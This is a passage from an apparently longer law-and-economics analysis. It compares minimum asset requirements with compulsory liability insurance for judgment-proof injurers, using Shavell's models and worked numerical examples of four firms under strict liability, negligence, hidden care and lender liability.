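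In these figures, the second effect is much milder than the first, since it removes 15% of what the person has at stake rather than 80%. Its size depends on the chance of an accident, which is 6% if a fair premium for $500,000 of cover is $30,000. If the chance were one in a thousand, the premium would be $500 and would make almost no difference to his care. If it were 30%, the premium would take three-quarters of his assets. Premium moral hazard is serious when the expected cost of the required cover is large compared with what the injurer owns.

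Both effects follow from one expression. After an accident, the injurer still owes h − c once the insurer has paid, and he has y − π left to pay it with. He loses whichever is smaller. For cover up to h, his expected wealth, net of the cost of care, is therefore

y − π − x − p(x)min(y − π, h − c)

and because π doesn't respond to x, he chooses his care by

1 = −p′(x)min(y − π, h − c)

Without insurance, the injurer stands to lose min(y, h) in an accident. Insurance lowers this to min(y − π, h − c), because the premium π reduces his assets and the cover c reduces the share of the harm he must pay himself, so he takes less care. His care was already no higher than the optimal level x*, so the social cost of his activity rises.

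Under an insurance requirement of z, with z no more than h, an injurer with assets below z buys the least cover he can, as he did when insurers could see care. He then has y − π + c = z, which means that h − c is at least as large as y − π. An accident takes everything he has left, so only premium moral hazard is at work. His expected cost is the premium, the care and the expected loss of his remaining assets:

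π + x + p(x)(y − π) = x + p(x)(c + y − π) = x + p(x)z

This sum has the same form as before, but x is lower because he no longer chooses x to minimize it.

The sum is still higher than what he expected to pay without the rule, because x + p(x)z is more than x + p(x)y at any level of care, and the lowest value of x + p(x)y is x(y) + p(x(y))y. So the requirement raises the minimum gain at which he enters, but lowers his care if he does enter. Whether it does any good depends on which effect matters more.

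The wording of the requirement also matters. Shavell's 1986 and 2000 papers examine a rule under which everyone must buy cover for the whole harm, whatever they own. Then h − c is zero, so the injurer has nothing at stake and takes no care. In the 1986 paper, an electricity company with a net worth of $200 million must hold a $1 billion policy, about the harm that a serious accident could cause. It might well skip extra safety inspections that do not affect its premium, although it might have paid for them if its own $200 million had been at risk. Under the 2005 rule, with z at $1 billion, the company's own assets count towards the total, so it would buy a little over $800 million of cover and would still lose its remaining assets if a serious accident happened.

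### Either remedy can win

When insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement does better than the best asset floor. Shavell's fifth proposition is that when they can't, the best insurance requirement may be better or worse than the best floor. The case for having any insurance requirement is also weaker. The condition E(g) < p(0)h no longer guarantees that a small requirement is worthwhile, because even a small one reduces the care of people who have slightly more than nothing and must now pay a premium.

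Shavell proves the proposition with two examples. In the first, the activity causes harm of 100 with probability 0.1 regardless of care, so the expected harm is 10. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity and one-third would gain 15. Ideally, only those who gain 15 would take part.

A person with assets of y expects to pay 0.1y. If y is below 50, this is less than 5, so everyone enters. Their average gain is 8.3 and the expected harm is 10, so society is better off if the whole group stays out. Above 50, those who would gain 5 choose to stay out. The best asset floor is therefore 50, though it has the usual defect of excluding people with assets below 50 who would gain 15.

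Now suppose the state sets z at 100 instead. Everyone faces an expected cost of 10, so those who gain 5 stay out whatever their assets. The premium for full cover is 10, so anyone with assets of at least 10 can take part. The people who gain 15 and have assets between 10 and 50 now enter, and each adds 5 to welfare. Insurance does better here because its price separates people with high gains from people with low ones, which an asset floor can't do, and because there was no care for it to weaken. A requirement just above 50 would be slightly better, since it would keep out the same people with a premium of only about 5. Shavell shows in the appendix that the result still holds if care has a small effect on the probability.

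The second example reverses the result. The harm is again 100. People have assets of 20 or 50 and gain 5 or 13 from taking part, with all four combinations equally common. Without care, the probability of harm is 0.15. Spending 2.49 on care lowers it to 0.10. Care is worth taking because it reduces expected harm from 15 to 10, so the total cost of taking part falls from 15 to 12.49. Someone who gains 13 therefore produces a net gain of 0.51 if he is careful and a net loss of 2 if he isn't, while someone who gains 5 should never take part.

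For a person with assets of 50, care reduces the expected loss by 5% of 50, which is 2.50. He just finds it worth 2.49. He then faces a cost of 7.49, so he enters if he gains 13 and stays out if he gains 5. In other words, people with 50 behave ideally without any help. For a person with 20, care is worth only 1, so he takes none, expects to pay 3, and enters at either gain. A floor of 50 deals with this perfectly by excluding everyone with 20. With one person of each kind, the total is 0.51. (Shavell's figure of 0.13 is the average per person.)

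No insurance requirement does as well. When z is at most 20, nobody has to insure, and both of the poorer people enter and take no care. When z is between 20 and 50, the poorer people have to insure, which gives them even less reason to be careful. Their expected cost is then 0.15z, so the one who gains 5 drops out once z passes 33.3. The one who gains 13 still enters, because his expected cost is only 7.5 even at z = 50.

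When z rises above 50, the richer people must also insure. They had preferred taking care by a margin of only 0.01, so they stop once the premium exceeds 0.2, which happens when z is about 51.8. From there until z reaches 86.7, both people who gain 13 take part and neither takes care.

If the requirement is above 86.7, a careless person expects to pay more than 13, so the poorer people finally stay out. But a richer person who met this requirement would have less than 46 left after paying the premium, and care would save him less than 2.3. He would therefore be careless too, and because he would face the same cost, he would also stay out.

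| Rule | People with assets of 20 | People with assets of 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| z up to 33.3 | Both enter, no care: −12 | One enters, with care: 0.51 | −11.49 |
| z from 33.3 to 51.8 | One enters, no care: −2 | One enters, with care: 0.51 | −1.49 |
| z from 51.8 to 86.7 | One enters, no care: −2 | One enters, no care: −2 | −4 |
| z above 86.7 | Neither enters: 0 | Neither enters: 0 | 0 |
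| Asset floor of 50 | Neither may enter: 0 | One enters, with care: 0.51 | 0.51 |

The example proves that the floor can do better than compulsory insurance, but a small change in the numbers can remove its advantage. If care cost 2.1 instead of 2.49, the richer people would still take care after paying the premium at z = 87. The poorer people would stay out at that level, so insurance would produce the same result as the floor. Still, the situation behind the example isn't contrived. The floor does better because assets happen to be a good guide to who should take part, and because the people above the floor take care only if everything they own is at stake.

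### The four firms when care is hidden

In the running example (amounts in millions of dollars), suppose that z is 1,000 and insurers can't see care. A firm with assets of 90 used to spend 2 on care without insurance. If it kept doing so, the fair premium for the cover it needs would be about 31. But a firm that has paid 31 has only 59 left to lose, and would spend 1.4. Insurers would then need about 39, which would reduce its care again, and so on. The process settles where two conditions hold together:

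1 + x = √(0.1(90 − π))

π = p(x)(910 + π)

The first condition gives the care that the firm chooses after paying the premium, and the second makes the premium fair for that care. Both hold when the premium is about 45, half of what the firm owns. The firm then has cover of about 955, spends 1.12 on care, and has a 4.7% chance of causing harm, up from 3.3%.

Both conditions also hold at a premium of about 71. The firm would then have only 19 left to lose, so it would spend just 0.4 on care and have a 7.2% chance of causing harm, which would justify the high premium. Shavell's proofs treat the break-even premium as if there were only one. The figures here use the lower one, 45, because competition should lead to it. An insurer makes a profit at any premium between 45 and 71; at 60, for example, it would expect claims of 56. If every insurer charged 71, a rival could therefore profit by charging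 less, because its customer would take more care. At 71, neither of the firms with 90 would enter.

At the lower premium, firms with assets of 90 each face an expected cost of 48.3. The one that gains 20 stays out, and the one that gains 50 enters and adds 1.7 to the total. Firms with assets of 250 pay a premium of about 16, which is small compared with their assets, and their care falls only from 4 to 3.84. They each face an expected cost of 24.5, so the one that gains 20 stays out and the one that gains 50 enters and adds 25.5. The total is 27.2.

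The table compares this with the earlier results. The last column gives the total if only the two firms that gain 50 existed.

| Regime | Assets 90, gain 20 | Assets 90, gain 50 | Assets 250, gain 20 | Assets 250, gain 50 | Total | High-gain firms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −15.3 | 14.7 | −4 | 26 | 21.3 | 40.7 |
| Asset floor of 250 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 26 | 22 | 26 |
| z = 1,000, insurers see care | 1 | 31 | 1 | 31 | 64 | 62 |
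| z = 1,000, care hidden | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 25.5 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Cover of 1,000 whatever the assets, care hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compulsory insurance loses most of its advantage when insurers cannot observe care, but with all four firms it still does better than the minimum asset requirement. That is entirely because it keeps firms out. Compared with having no rule, it saves 19.3 by excluding the two firms that gain 20, and loses 13.5 because the other two take less care. Each remaining firm is more dangerous than before, but total expected harm falls from 106.7 to about 68 because only two firms operate.

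If all the firms are high-gain, there are none to keep out, so full insurance saves nothing. It still reduces care, which lowers the total by 13.5, from 40.7 to 27.2. In this case, having no asset floor is better than any floor and much better than full insurance.

Shavell makes the same point more generally in his second remark, where he notes that requiring full insurance (z = h) may or may not be better than the best floor. Suppose that almost everyone's gain exceeds p(0)h, the expected harm when nobody takes care. Then almost everyone should take part, even the careless, and the best floor is zero. For injurers with assets below h, requiring full insurance can only do damage, because they either can't pay the premium or pay it and become less careful. If each of the four firms gained 200, for instance, a requirement of 1,000 would lower the total by about 27, whereas the same requirement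 raised it by 42.7 when insurers could see care.

The ranking depends mainly on two things. The first is how many people would enter who shouldn't, and whether their gains or their assets identify them better. A premium discourages people with low gains, while a floor excludes people with low assets. The second is how much the premium reduces the remaining injurers' stake, and how strongly their care responds. The firm with 90 loses half its stake and 13 of its contribution of 14.7. The firm with 250 loses 6% of its stake and 0.5 of its contribution. How strongly care responds in real industries is an empirical question.

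Hidden care gives a second reason to require less than full cover, besides poor injurers' difficulty in paying. Extra cover can reduce care without keeping more firms out. If the government lowers z from 1,000 to 800 in the example, the two firms that gain 20 still stay out. But the smaller premium gives the firm with 90 more to lose, so it spends 1.4 on care instead of 1.1, and the total rises from 27.2 to about 33.

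Hidden care also makes full cover much harder for poor firms to buy. Any firm with assets of 10 could buy it when insurers could observe care, but a firm with less than about 86 can't when care is hidden. Whatever premium an insurer charges such a firm, the firm will be so careless after paying it that the insurer expects to lose money. In this example, requiring full insurance when care is hidden excludes almost the same poor firms as an asset floor of 86 would. The claim that an insurance requirement is easier to meet than an asset floor therefore also depends on insurers being able to observe care. Faure regards insolvency as the main argument for compulsory liability insurance, but warns about cases where moral hazard has no cure or too little insurance is available. In the model, moral hazard that can't be cured can cause the shortage of insurance.

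### Deductibles and accident records

Insurers can encourage care that they can't see, most obviously by leaving part of the loss with the customer. In an example from Shavell's 2000 paper, a $1,000 safety device cuts the chance of a $100,000 harm from 10% to 7%. A person with $150,000 buys $60,000 of cover and bears the other $40,000. The device then saves him $1,200 on average, so he buys it. The insurer can predict this without seeing the device, so it charges $4,200. Full cover would have cost him $10,000, because he wouldn't have bought the device.

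This works because he has the $40,000. The device is worth buying only if his share of the loss exceeds $33,333, and an injurer with assets of $20,000 can't lose that much. His policy may require him to bear the first $40,000, but he has less than $20,000 left after paying the premium. Deductibles are therefore least effective for judgment-proof injurers, who are the reason for compulsory insurance.

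Shavell's requirement already includes the largest deductible that such an injurer can pay. With z at 1,000, the firm with 90 has cover of 955 and bears the other 45, which is all it has left. The firm could not pay a higher deductible, so the insurer or the victims would have to bear the difference. An explicit deductible helps if some accidents are smaller. Without one, the policy of 955 would cover all the harm in an accident that caused harm of 500, and the firm would lose nothing. If the firm had to pay the first 45, it would lose as much in that accident as in the worst one.

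Gómez reports that motor insurers rarely use deductibles for liability, although they often do when they insure the customer's own property. Instead, they look at a driver's past accidents and raise the premium after a claim. Shavell agrees that the prospect of higher premiums gives even fully insured people some reason to be careful.

But this method works better for minor car accidents than for disasters because, as Gómez points out, an accident record predicts less when the harmful event is rare. A firm with a 1% chance of a disaster each year will probably go decades without one, so a clean record may reflect either care or luck. And if a disaster takes all the firm's assets, the firm won't be in business to pay the next year's premium.

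### Cover for the gap only

Polborn (1998), in *Mandatory insurance and the judgment-proof problem*, is more optimistic about compulsory cover. According to Gómez, Polborn finds that if the harm has a fixed size and the cover is at least as large as the gap between the harm and the driver's assets, drivers will take at least as much care as they would without insurance. This might be because, if a policy pays only for the part of the harm that the driver could never have paid, he seems to have as much to lose as before.

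In the running example, the firm with 90 buys just enough cover to fill the gap between the harm and its remaining assets, and its care falls from 2 to 1.12 because the premium comes out of the 90. Gómez's result would hold for this cover if the premium were negligible, or if it came out of income that victims could never have reached. It can't hold for cover much larger than the gap, and Gómez himself says later in the same article that drivers who must insure against the whole harm will take no care. Shavell remarked in 2005 that the earlier work on compulsory insurance, including Polborn's, had not fully analysed the moral hazard that arises when insurers can't observe care, and premium moral hazard seems to be the part missing here.

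Gómez's practical lesson still holds. He thinks requiring cover for the gap is better in theory than requiring cover for the whole harm, though more expensive to administer, presumably because someone has to find out what each driver owns. In the table, requiring cover for the gap produces 27.2, while requiring cover for the whole harm produces nothing. With cover of 1,000 and no care, the premium is 100, which the firms with 90 can't pay and which exceeds what either firm with 250 would gain.

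### Banning liability insurance

If insurers cannot observe care, the state could forbid liability insurance instead of requiring it. The Soviet Union prohibited it altogether, and Shavell quotes Tunc's remark that such insurance "would have been unthinkable" at the beginning of the nineteenth century because people would have thought it immoral. The United States still restricts cover for punitive damages and for many intentional acts, especially crimes.

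A ban on insurance would not affect the four firms, which are risk-neutral and wouldn't buy insurance voluntarily. It affects only risk-averse injurers who would otherwise buy it. Shavell's example is a person with assets of $20,000 who faces liabilities of up to $100,000 and would like to buy $25,000 of cover. If the law forbids this, his whole $20,000 is at risk and he takes more care.

Polborn argued that a ban on liability insurance can never be desirable. Shavell accepts that this is correct in Polborn's model, but attributes it to the assumption that every accident causes the same amount of harm. Under that assumption, an injurer who buys insurance buys enough for the victim to be fully compensated, because a smaller policy would not benefit the injurer. If insurance makes him less careful, he pays for it himself through his premium and his share of the damages, so a ban would make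 him worse off without helping anyone.

This argument fails when harm can vary in size. The person with $25,000 of cover may have bought it to protect his savings in small accidents, but the victim of a $100,000 accident still goes partly unpaid. His insurance makes him less careful about both kinds of accident, and victims bear some of the loss this causes in the large ones.

A ban, however, leaves risk-averse people exposed to the risk of losing everything they own, and some will give up the activity because of it. Shavell thought in 1986 that this might be a good thing where most injurers have very few assets and most of them shouldn't be taking part anyway. He suspected that elsewhere a ban would discourage too many people, such as teenagers who would no longer drive. By 2000 he was suggesting that a ban might be right mainly for things like crime, where deterrence is already seriously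 inadequate and insurers have little chance of observing the relevant behaviour.

Gómez prefers to keep the insurance and punish careless driving directly with administrative and criminal penalties, so that accidents fall to their level without insurance and drivers are still protected against ruin. Whether this works for judgment-proof injurers depends on the penalty. A person who can't pay damages can't pay a large fine either. Prison or the loss of a licence would still deter him, but Shavell notes that criminal sanctions are expensive to impose, and the authorities would have to detect the carelessness that the insurer couldn't see.

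## How the comparison changes with the kind of harm, the liability rule and the victim

In his comparison, Shavell assumes that care makes accidents less likely but no less harmful, that care takes effort rather than money, that injurers are strictly liable, and that the victims are strangers. For many dangerous activities, at least one of these assumptions does not hold, and some of the earlier results depend on them.

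### When care limits the damage

Some precautions make accidents less harmful but not less likely. *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) gives the example of lifeboats, which greatly reduce the harm if a ship sinks.

An injurer who controls the size of the harm can, in effect, choose whether to be judgment-proof. If it limits the harm to what it can pay, it bears the whole cost of an accident, so it takes the best level of care. Otherwise an accident costs it everything it owns, however far the harm exceeds its assets, so it takes no care because a little would save it nothing.

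Let the probability p be fixed and let the harm h(x) fall as care rises. A careful injurer has an expected cost of x* + p·h(x*), and a careless one expects to lose py. The injurer is careful only if py is at least as large as the cost of being careful, which means

y ≥ h(x*) + x*/p

Suppose that p is 1% and h(x) = 10,000/(1 + x), with amounts in millions of dollars. Expected harm is then 100/(1 + x), as in the running example, so the best level of care is still 9 and the social cost is still 19. A firm that takes this much care would cause harm of 1,000 in an accident, but only firms with assets of at least 1,900 take it. A firm with assets of 1,500 could pay for the harm it would cause if it took care, but it takes none, because it then expects to lose only 15 instead of 19. If it has an accident, the harm is 10,000.

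The four firms with assets of 90 and 250 also take no care. Each costs society 100, so their total contribution is −260, compared with 21.3 when care affected the probability of harm.

Shavell's condition for a positive asset floor compares the average gain with the expected harm when nobody takes care. Kim and Koh found that the condition still holds under this change, because people with no assets behave the same way in both models. His result that the best floor is always below the harm fails. It relied on firms just short of full solvency behaving almost ideally, but here a firm with assets of 1,899 costs society 100 instead of 19. The table gives the best floor when gains are spread evenly between zero and some maximum.

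| Largest gain | Best floor if care lowers the probability | Best floor if care limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39 | 1,900 |
| 150 | 18 | 1,900 |
| 185 | 12 | 1,500 |
| 190 | 11 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

If the largest gain is 181 or less, the best floor is 1,900 and excludes every judgment-proof firm. If the largest gain is 185, the best floor admits some of these firms but is still above 1,000, the harm that a careful firm would cause. The best floor never reaches 10,000, the harm that careless firms cause, so a weaker version of Shavell's result still holds. The floor is also more sensitive to mistakes. A regulator who thinks the largest gain is 200 will set no floor, although the best floor is 1,900 if the true figure is 181.

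Insurance still does at least as well as a minimum asset requirement in Kim and Koh's model, and the best insurance requirement is at least as high as the best asset requirement. With z at 1,900, a firm needs assets of 19 to take part. All four firms take full care and together contribute 64, as they did when care affected the probability of harm and insurers could observe that care.

The requirement has to reach the threshold, though. A regulator might set z at 1,000, the harm that a careful firm would cause. Each firm would then face an expected cost of 10 without care and 19 with it, so none would take care and the total would stay at −260. A requirement of 1,800 would also fail. In Shavell's model, by contrast, setting z at half the harm reduced the total only from 64 to 59. When care limits the damage, requiring too much cover is much safer than requiring too little. With a requirement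 of 3,000, the total from these firms would still be 64, though any firm with assets below 30 would be excluded.

Kim and Koh state that insurance creates no moral hazard in their model because the probability of an accident is fixed. But care changes the size of the claim, so an ordinary liability policy, which pays only what the customer owes, would create moral hazard. They avoid this in their proofs by assuming that the insurer pays the full cover after any accident, whatever the harm. With z at 1,900, a firm with assets of 90 buys cover of about 1,830, so if it limited the harm to 1,000, it would keep the other 830.

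If insurers can see care, this makes no difference, because a careful firm pays a lower premium. If they can't, the firm with 90 has about 72 left after paying its premium, and it wouldn't spend even 1 on care to avoid a 1% chance of losing that. All four firms would be careless again and the total would return to −260. Kim and Koh's result therefore extends Shavell's case for insurance when insurers can see care, but not when they can't.

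Many precautions reduce both the probability and the size of the harm, as when a motorist slows down. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that, with such precautions, an injurer whose assets are below the threshold takes some care, but too little, and takes more as its assets rise. At the threshold, its care jumps to the best level.

An injurer who uses separate precautions to prevent accidents and to limit their harm may even spend too much on prevention. For example, a shipowner without the assets to pay for a sinking may buy no lifeboats and then spend too much on navigation equipment. A sinking without lifeboats costs him more than it would if he had taken the best precautions, so he has more reason to avoid one.

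### When care costs money

An injurer who pays for care in cash has only y − x left to lose. Its expected cost is x + p(x)(y − x), and it chooses care by

1 − p(x) = −p′(x)(y − x)

The left side is the subsidised price of a dollar of care.

*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that such an injurer may take too little care or too much, and that richer injurers don't always take more. Both effects are tiny in the running example, where care lowers the probability of a harm of 1,000. Firms with assets between 999 and about 1,009 spend up to 9.05 on care instead of 9. A firm with 1,010 can pay in full after buying care, so it spends 9.

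The effects are larger when accidents are likely. Suppose the harm is 10 and its probability is 0.9/(1 + x). The best level of care is 2, which leaves a 30% chance of an accident. A firm with assets of 12 spends 2.4, while a firm with 12.5 spends 2. Shavell's proof that there is a single best floor relied on social costs falling as assets rise, up to the level of the harm, but here they can rise. A firm with assets of 9 spends exactly 2 on care, so its activity costs society 5, while the firm with 12 spends too much and its activity costs 5.05. Shavell ignored the problem, which seems reasonable for rare disasters.

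Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, found that judgment-proof injurers take excessive care only when precautions lower the probability of an accident. When care affects only the size of the harm, a judgment-proof injurer with assets y who spends x on care and has an accident with probability p faces an expected cost of x + p(y − x). This cost rises with x, so the injurer takes no care.

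Cash costs of care have a larger effect on which firms can afford compulsory insurance. When care took only effort, a firm in the running example needed assets of 10 to buy full cover, and a slightly poorer firm could lower its premium by taking more care. If care costs money, the firm must pay for both care and the premium, which together cost at least 19, the minimum of x + p(x)h. A firm with less than that can no longer qualify by taking more care. The requirement is still far easier to meet than an asset floor of 1,000, but it excludes firms with assets between 10 and 19 that could previously take part.

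### Under a negligence rule

Under the negligence rule, an injurer owes nothing if it took due care, the care the legal standard demands. Suppose courts in the running example set the standard at 9, the best level. A firm that meets it spends 9 on care and has no other expected costs. A firm that falls short is liable for any harm, so it would choose the same care as under strict liability.

The firm with assets of 250 has a private cost of 9 under strict liability, so under negligence it is just willing to meet the standard, and any richer firm prefers to. Under strict liability, only firms with assets of 1,000 or more take this much care. Shavell proved in 1986 that, under negligence, the asset level at which injurers begin to take the best care is always below the harm. The table compares totals for the four firms, assuming that the firm with 250 meets the standard.

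| Requirement | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 31.3 |
| Asset floor of 250 | 22 | 32 |
| z = 1,000, insurers see care | 64 | 64 |
| z = 1,000, care hidden | 27.2 | 33.7 |

The floor adds 0.7 under either rule because it excludes the same two careless firms. Shavell pointed out in 2002 that parties too poor to take due care become, in effect, strictly liable. When insurers cannot observe care, they can still expect the firms with 250 in assets to meet the standard and so charge them nothing, which avoids premium moral hazard. The firms with 90 behave as they did before.

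Negligence does less than strict liability to keep harmful firms out. A firm that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so in the running example it enters at any gain above 9, although its activity costs society 19. Compulsory insurance doesn't correct this, because a firm that insurers know to be careful pays no premium. A firm with a gain of 15 therefore enters under negligence, at a net loss to society of 4, whereas it would stay out under strict liability with full cover.

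Free cover also has the advantage that poor firms can afford it. A firm with assets of 8 and a gain of 150 could not pay for full cover under strict liability unless it took extra care. Under negligence it can put in effort of 9, pay no premium and contribute 131. Shavell remarked in 2005 that a negligence rule wouldn't alter the character of his conclusions. That seems right for minimum asset requirements, but compulsory insurance has less effect on entry under negligence and excludes fewer poor firms.

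These calculations assume that courts can judge how careful an injurer was, whereas the state in Shavell's model can't observe care. Both assumptions can hold if investigators can determine after an accident how careful the injurer was, even though a regulator could not have monitored that care all along.

#### Asking less of poorer injurers

*Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2003) finds that courts can get a poor injurer to take more care by setting a lower standard of care. In the running example, the firm with assets of 90 expects to pay 5 if it ignores the standard, so it will meet any standard up to 5. Lowering the standard from 9 to 5 therefore raises its spending on care from 2 to 5, and the social cost of its activity falls from 35.3 to 21.7. In the paper's own example, tailoring the standard reduces a poor injurer's chance of causing an accident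 by 63%.

With a standard of 5 for the poorer firms and 9 for the richer ones, the four firms contribute a total of 58.7 without having to insure. This is close to the 64 they contribute with full insurance and observable care. An asset floor of 250 would reduce the total to 32, because the firms it excludes now make a positive contribution on average.

Courts would need to know what each injurer owns. If they had to apply one standard to everyone, a standard of 5 would produce 53.3, still well above the 31.3 from a standard of 9. The richer firms would be less careful, but this would cost society only 2.7 per firm. Ganuza and Gomez show that a wealthier population usually calls for a higher standard, but not always, because the best standard also depends on how wealth is distributed. They concede that their rule doesn't work if injurers can manipulate their assets, since it would reward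 them for having less to lose.

#### Accidents that care would not have prevented

The advantage of negligence depends on careless injurers paying for every accident, including those that would have happened even with due care. Legal doctrine often exempts them from paying for those accidents. *Insolvency and Biased Standards* (Stremitzer and Tabbach 2009) uses Marcel Kahan's example of a cricket ground whose fence should be 10 feet high but is only 9. The owner should pay if a ball crosses between 9 and 10 feet, but not if it crosses higher.

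If courts can apply this rule exactly, negligence produces no more care than strict liability. A firm with assets of 250 that spends 4 on care has a 2% chance of causing harm, but it would have had a 1% chance even with due care. It therefore has only a 1% chance of losing its assets. This lowers its total expected cost from 9 to 6.5, so it no longer meets the standard. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also found that, once courts consider causation, negligence may do better than strict liability, worse, or equally well.

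Usually nobody can tell which accidents due care would have prevented. Under proportional liability, a careless injurer pays after every accident, but only the share of the harm that matches the probability that its carelessness was the cause. If the firm with 250 were careless, that probability would be one half, so it would owe 500 after an accident. It would still lose everything and its expected cost would again be 9, so it meets the standard. Stremitzer and Tabbach prove that proportional liability produces the same care as full liability at every level of wealth, provided the standard is right.

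Proportional liability does better than full liability if courts set the standard of care too high, as they may when they judge precautions with hindsight. Suppose the standard is 12 in the running example. Under full liability, firms with assets below about 423 ignore the standard and take too little care, while richer firms spend 12, which is too much. Under proportional liability, firms with assets of at least about 379 take good care, spending 9.

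The same paper gives a formula for the assets an injurer needs before it will take due care. Cutting care from x* to x saves x* − x but exposes the injurer to a probability p(x) of losing its assets. It won't do this if its assets are at least

the largest value of (x* − x)/p(x)

over all levels of care below x*. In the running example, the largest value is 250, at x = 4. When care limits the harm, the formula gives x*/p, or 900, compared with 1,900 under strict liability. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest also favour negligence, with damages equal to the harm, wherever care can affect the harm's size.

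Stremitzer and Tabbach suggest that legislators could use the formula to set minimum capital or compulsory cover. Their model has no entry decision, so the formula leaves out the loss from worthwhile firms that a minimum capital requirement would exclude. It looks more useful for setting compulsory cover. If insurers can observe firms' care, a requirement of z = 250 under negligence is just enough to make all four firms take due care and contribute a total of 64. Under strict liability, reaching that total took a requirement of 1,000.

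### When the victims are customers

A firm's customers can protect themselves in a way that strangers can't, by paying less for a risky product or refusing to buy it. Shavell concluded in 2002 that minimum asset requirements are generally undesirable when the victims are customers. If a fully solvent firm can charge r, a firm with assets y below the harm h can charge only

r − p(x)(h − y)

because its customers expect to bear p(x)(h − y) themselves. The firm therefore pays for all the expected harm, partly in damages and partly through its lower price. If customers can see its care and its assets, it takes the best level of care and sells only when the product is worth its full social cost.

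If customers can see a firm's assets but not its care, they cannot reward it for extra care, so it takes too little. But they can work out from its assets how careful it will be, and they buy only if the product is worth more than its social cost at that level of care. A minimum asset requirement can therefore only prevent sales that should go ahead.

We can see how much this matters from the four firms if we now define each firm's gain as the value of its product to a customer minus the cost of making it.

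| Who can see care | No requirement | Asset floor of 250 | z = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and insurers | 64 | 32 | 64 |
| Insurers only | 40.7 | 26 | 64 |
| Nobody | 40.7 | 26 | 27.2 |

Without a requirement, customers who can't see how much care a firm takes still refuse to buy from the two firms whose products are worth only 20. The total is 40.7, the same as a regulator could achieve if it knew every firm's gain.

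Shavell's proof covers only asset requirements. In this example, compulsory insurance still helps if insurers can observe how much care the firms take and customers can't. If nobody can observe it, compulsory insurance reduces the total to 27.2, because the premiums lead the firms to take less care.

Customers may not know a firm's assets either, but Shavell argues that firms will reveal them, for instance in a report certified by an accountant. If some firms stayed silent, customers would assume each had the average assets of the silent group. The richest firms in the group could then charge more by disclosing. After they disclosed, the average would fall and the next richest would have the same reason to disclose, until nearly every firm had.

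If firms can't prove what they own, a minimum asset requirement may be useful. Shavell gives an example with four firms and two customers, each of whom values the product at 20. Two firms have no assets, and their products have a 50% chance of causing harm of 100. The other two could pay for the harm and would spend 10 on care to eliminate the risk. If production costs 5, the careful firms need a price of at least 15, but the careless firms would sell at that price too. Customers can't tell the firms apart, so they expect to lose 25. That raises the full price to 40, and nobody buys. A minimum asset requirement would remove the careless firms and let the careful ones sell.

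Shavell replies that a state able to enforce a floor must be able to observe assets, so it could publish them instead. Publication works only if customers understand what the figures imply. In 1986 he suggested that victims might not insure themselves because they don't understand the size of the risk they face. Customers who make the same mistake would pay too much for a dangerous product, and a floor could again prevent sales that do more harm than good.

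Shavell recommended limiting asset requirements to activities whose victims are not customers. The victims of a chemical spill, or of a severe accident with an AI system, could include many people who never bought anything from the firm. If an activity endangers both customers and other people, the price reflects only the risk to customers, so the case for an asset requirement depends on the harm to the others.

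## Firms that choose how much they have to lose

So far, each of the four firms has had assets fixed at $90 million or $250 million. But owners can usually put more money into a firm, take some out, or pledge its property to a bank. A capital requirement that leads owners to put money in can improve care as well as keep firms out, but it may do neither if they can take the money out again.

### Owners who can add capital

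*How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) studies an owner who puts some of her wealth into a hazardous firm and borrows the rest. An accident would ruin the firm, but she would keep the wealth she hadn't invested. *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1995) explains that how careful she is depends on how much more she earns from the firm if there is no accident. This difference grows with her investment, so a minimum equity requirement makes her more careful. The best requirement is the most she can invest.

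In the running example, suppose the owners of each of the two firms with 90 have another 160 outside the company. They wouldn't invest it voluntarily, because their private cost is 5 with 90 at stake and 9 with 250 at stake. If a floor of 250 makes them invest it, they raise their care from 2 to 4, and the social cost of each firm's activity falls from 35.3 to 24. The four firms together then contribute 44, twice as much as when the same floor excluded the poorer two.

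In setting the minimum asset requirement, Shavell has to weigh the harmful firms it keeps out against the worthwhile ones it also keeps out. Pitchford doesn't face this tradeoff, because his model has one owner with a given amount of wealth, and a requirement excludes her only if it exceeds her wealth. Shavell accepts that the best requirement in his own model would be higher if injurers could adjust their assets, since fewer worthwhile injurers would have to drop out. But he expects it to stay below the harm, because raising capital costs something. The table gives the four firms' total contribution. In the last column, owners give up a 5% return on any capital they add.

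| Floor | Owners can't add capital | Adding capital is free | Adding capital costs 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| 250 | 22 | 44 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 64 | 0 |

If capital is free, a minimum asset requirement equal to the harm of 1,000 works perfectly. If capital costs 5%, a firm with 250 would pay 37.5 to add the other 750. With the 19 it already pays for care and expected damages, its total cost would be 56.5, so even the firms that gain 50 would leave.

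Boyer and Laffont object that Pitchford takes the owner's wealth as given. If owners need to invest only what they have, people with little wealth may end up owning the hazardous firms. They suggest that the law could instead require owners to have wealth equal to the harm, but that would exclude worthwhile firms again. They also find it unclear whether anyone knows the owner's wealth. In the model, the owner can hide whatever she doesn't invest, yet she can pay her lender up to everything she owns. To require owners to invest as much as they can, a regulator would have to find out how much that is.

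### Making lenders or parents liable

Making a lender liable for its borrower's accidents can partly replace a minimum asset requirement. Suppose the law makes the lender pay victims 250 after an accident, and the owner has 250 in all. The lender can require her to pledge the full 250 and collect it if there is an accident. She then has as much to lose as under a minimum asset requirement of 250, so she takes the same care. This is why Pitchford finds that the best lender liability and the best equity requirement are equally efficient, although lender liability can transfer more money from the lender to victims.

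Making the lender pay the full 1,000 is worse. The lender can't recover the other 750 from the owner after an accident, so it has to charge her about 16 when no accident happens. She then has less to lose from an accident, and her care falls to 3.84, the same level as when she had to buy insurance and the insurer couldn't see her care (premium moral hazard).

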